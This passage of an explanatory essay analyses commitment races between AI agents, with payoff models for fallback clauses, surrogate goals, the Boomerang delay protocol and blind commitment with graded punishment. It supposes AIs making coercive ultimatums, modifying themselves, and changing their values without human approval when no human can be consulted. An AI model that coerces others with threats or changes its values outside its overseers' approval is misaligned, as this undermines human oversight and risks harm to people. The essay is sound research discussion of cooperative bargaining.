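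The game also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one side always rushes and the other always waits. The payoffs are 60 and 40 with or without the clause, and no collisions occur. The clause therefore makes no difference if the parties have an accepted way of deciding who goes first. The symmetric equilibrium better describes strangers drawn from a large population who copy whatever has worked for others. With clauses in place, rushing has a higher payoff than waiting if fewer than 20 per cent of them rush, and a lower one if more do, so the share tends towards 20 per cent.

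Both kinds of equilibrium assume that the sides predict each other's behaviour correctly, which agents that commit in ignorance often can't do. A side that has to guess should rush if it thinks the chance of meeting another rusher is below 10 per cent, or below 20 per cent if there is a fallback clause. If both sides make the same guess, the results are as follows.

| Each side's estimate that the other will rush | Without a clause | With a clause |
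|---|---|---|
| **5%** | both rush: −50 each | both rush: 0 each |
| **15%** | both wait: 50 each | both rush: 0 each |
| **30%** | both wait: 50 each | both wait: 50 each |

The clause leaves each side 50 better off when both are overconfident enough to rush anyway, and 50 worse off when only the danger of war was holding them back. As with the choice between insisting and accepting 40 in the Costly War game, the overall effect depends on which kind of agent is more common. The symmetric equilibrium has no overconfident agents, so it doesn't show the clause's benefit to them.

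The model also fixes the demand at 60, though a side that can count on a fallback might demand more. It further assumes that the clauses always match. If they match in only half of all collisions, each side rushes about 13 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 48.7. The chance of war is then only slightly lower than without the clauses, at 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Participation independence means that an agent's demands don't depend on whether its counterpart has joined the scheme. It would help if the sides could see who had a clause before deciding whether to rush. Without participation independence, adding clauses lowers each side's expected payoff from 49 to 48, so neither wants to join. If both still rushed only 10 per cent of the time after joining, collisions would be as rare as before but less damaging, and each side's expected payoff would be 49.5. They would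 need some way to enforce this restraint, because each side could then expect 54 from rushing but only 49 from waiting.

If the sides choose their clauses and decide whether to rush without seeing each other's choices, participation independence holds automatically but doesn't prevent the increase in rushing. Each side expects the other to have a clause, so it rushes 20 per cent of the time whether or not the other has one. To bring the rate back to 10 per cent, the sides would have to satisfy foreknowledge independence, behaving as they would have if they had known beforehand that the other side had no clause.

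### When one side can see the other's commitment

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume in their theorems that players submit their programs simultaneously, but a race to commit matters because some commitments become visible before others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to rely on this assumption. He adds that someone needs to check this more precisely, since moving in sequence intuitively changes the incentives.

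One reason to expect the argument to survive is that a fallback at the PMM never makes refusing strictly better than giving way, even for a second mover who has already seen the demand.

The Scheduling Game shows how a fallback clause could hurt the player who commits first. Suppose player 2 sees player 1 move first and submit "always slot 1" with a clause naming slot 3. Player 2 would clearly prefer to give way if player 1 had no clause, but now gets a payoff of 1 either by giving way or by insisting with a matching clause. Player 1 therefore gets 3 or 1, depending on how player 2 breaks the tie. A player 1 who is certain of being first and of being seen should leave the clause out.

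If player 1 isn't certain of being first, the clause becomes useful again. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that player 2 has already locked in slot 2 with a matching clause. The clause then gains player 1 an average of 0.2. It is worth including as long as player 2, if still uncommitted when they see it, would choose slot 3 less than one time in eight. Verification delays make collisions more likely, so they give a hurried agent more reason to include a clause.

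The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study two further complications. An agent may broadcast its commitment early to influence what others commit to. More speculatively, advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. An agent could then resist a demand for 60 made only to exploit it, but accept the same demand made for a different reason. The existing results leave out such connections by assuming that each player either sees its own choice as negligible evidence about what others will choose or ignores that evidence.

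### Commitments that leave no room for a clause

An agent has to include a fallback clause before its commitment becomes final. If it hurriedly locks in "demand 60 under all circumstances", it can't add a fallback later, even if it comes to understand why it should have. Its opponent's clause won't help either, because that clause takes effect only if the agent has a matching one.

The agents most likely to leave out the clause are also the most likely to collide. Suppose that in the rushing model each side that rushes forgets the clause half the time. Both sides then have a clause in only a quarter of collisions. Each side rushes about 11 per cent of the time, and the chance of war remains at almost exactly 1 per cent. Even if all the agents that wait have clauses, this makes no difference because they never collide.

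DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways in which early decisions can shut out safe Pareto improvements. They can remove agents' incentive to adopt one, or they can make it impossible to implement one at all. His example of the second is developers who, as a precaution against misalignment, strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this problem by allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any human, but they might easily overlook it because the rule isn't about bargaining.

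Delaying irreversible commitments can be risky, even though it is the obvious advice. DiGiovanni notes that if counterparts are harder to persuade when one side moves first, an agent may lose the option of a safe Pareto improvement by committing to it too late.

As a compromise, an agent could commit early to the clause alone and leave its demand open. It would promise to accept a certain fallback from any counterpart with a matching clause, whatever it later demands. This promise doesn't claim a larger share, so it gives others less reason to race against it. But others would also learn early that a collision will do little harm, and that knowledge doubled the rate of rushing in the model. The race could also move from demands to fallbacks, because an agent could try to gain an advantage by being the first to commit to a particular fallback. If it will accept only a fallback that gives it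 55 and its opponent 30, an opponent who would otherwise face a payoff of −50 has good reason to agree.

### Whether capable agents would race at all

One reply to Kokotajlo is that only badly designed agents give in to whoever commits first. Suppose an agent considers $5 out of $10 fair, but its opponent demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the agent refuses. The agent can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share, however early it commits.

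In the rushing model without clauses, an agent can follow the same policy by accepting a demand for 60 with probability slightly below 10/11 and fighting otherwise. A rusher who meets such an agent expects just under 50. If everyone expects this policy, nobody gains by rushing, and no agent actually has to refuse. The policy therefore removes the advantage of being first, whereas a fallback clause leaves it in place.

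Following the policy can lower an agent's payoff against an opponent that has already committed. An agent that always gives way to such an opponent gets 40, but one that follows the policy expects only about 32. With matching fallback clauses, the agent has to refuse about one time in six instead of one in eleven, but each refusal leads to the fallback, and its expected payoff rises to about 33. The policy and the clauses can therefore work together.

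The policy deters only opponents who expect to meet it. A rusher expects about 50 against agents that follow the policy and 60 against agents that give way. If it expects to meet even a small proportion of agents that give way, and few other rushers, it still has a reason to rush. The policy also depends on an idea of fairness that the opponent may not share. An opponent who considers 60 its fair share can refuse an equal split on the same principle, and the two will sometimes fight even though each is trying to discourage greed.

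Kokotajlo answers that agents in a race may commit before they are wise enough to find such a policy. He has since said that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, but he isn't confident that people will build such agents. Designers may rely on a standard theory that tells an agent to make the best response to whatever its opponent does. A system may also pick up such a theory early and be caught in the race before it can adopt a better one. The reply itself describes what to do in a particular game, and its supporters haven't yet derived it from a general decision theory.

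Kokotajlo remains fairly optimistic. As one safeguard, he suggests that an agent avoid thinking in detail about what its opponents might commit to until it has found a way of bargaining with good general properties. This would give it time to think without learning what would tempt it to give in.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal, a protocol called Boomerang, changes the rules under which agents commit. Agents register their commitments with a shared institution, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only an agent whose period ends later may make its decision depend on the other's.

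Suppose the two AIs that each demand 60 per cent register their demands one second apart, before either has seen the other's. Both then have time to discover the conflict. The later AI can submit the decision "withdraw if the earlier commitment stands". If the earlier AI keeps its demand, it gets 60 per cent and the later one gets 40.

The decisions must stay secret until the deadline, because an agent that could prove early that it would never withdraw would start a new race. The rules therefore let anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets an earlier agent make its decision depend on a later commitment, so that the two can replace a hastily chosen outcome with one they both prefer.

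If both sides use the protocol as intended, a collision in the rushing model ends with 60 for one side and 40 for the other. If each is equally likely to be first, each gets 50 on average. Rushing then gives a higher payoff than waiting whatever the other side does, so both always rush. Nobody fights, and the average payoff rises to 50. The protocol makes the race harmless without slowing it down, and is much better for both sides than a fallback worth 0.

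It also requires much more cooperation. A later agent can still refuse to withdraw, hoping the earlier one will back down. Agents can commit somewhere else, or hand their decision to a trusted intermediary that makes it credible before the deadline. The institution also needs a common clock, but in the race Kokotajlo describes, "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the other. Two AIs that modify themselves years before they meet have no reason to register with the same institution. Fallback clauses can still help them if each can read the other's commitment once they meet.

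### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that superintelligent agents would be under little time pressure if they dealt with each other only by simulating what the other would do. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it looks at the other side's commitment and doesn't become too complex for the other side to simulate. An agent might try to win by turning itself into something like a rock with an ultimatum, which nobody can bargain with. But if its opponent commits before looking, the ultimatum comes too late to influence the opponent's decision.

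Two agents that commit blindly can still make incompatible demands, so the post proposes a graded punishment that keeps the loss small when the demands overlap only slightly. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment lowers the other side's share and so increases the punishment in return, but the process settles when each side has 47 per cent.

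The same rule leaves both sides with less when their demands overlap more. If both demand 60 per cent, each gets 20. If one demands 60 and the other 50, the greedier side gets 40 and the other gets 30, so the greedier side would have done better to ask for half. Unlike a fixed fallback, the rule therefore discourages greed. But if both sides can only choose between demanding 60 and waiting, as in the rushing model, getting 20 each from a collision raises each side's chance of rushing to one in three and lowers its expected payoff to 46.7.

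Within days, the author became less certain of the argument, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced by the opponent's commitment. The author then found a flaw that may be fatal. An agent could add an exception under which it yields to any opponent that made itself immovable before the opponent could know about the exception. This prevents some disastrous conflicts, and it can't encourage opponents to become immovable, since it excludes those who knew about it. But if many agents reason this way, an opponent that commits early without knowing whether it will work does win, and the race to commit first may return. The author still thinks that the graded punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.
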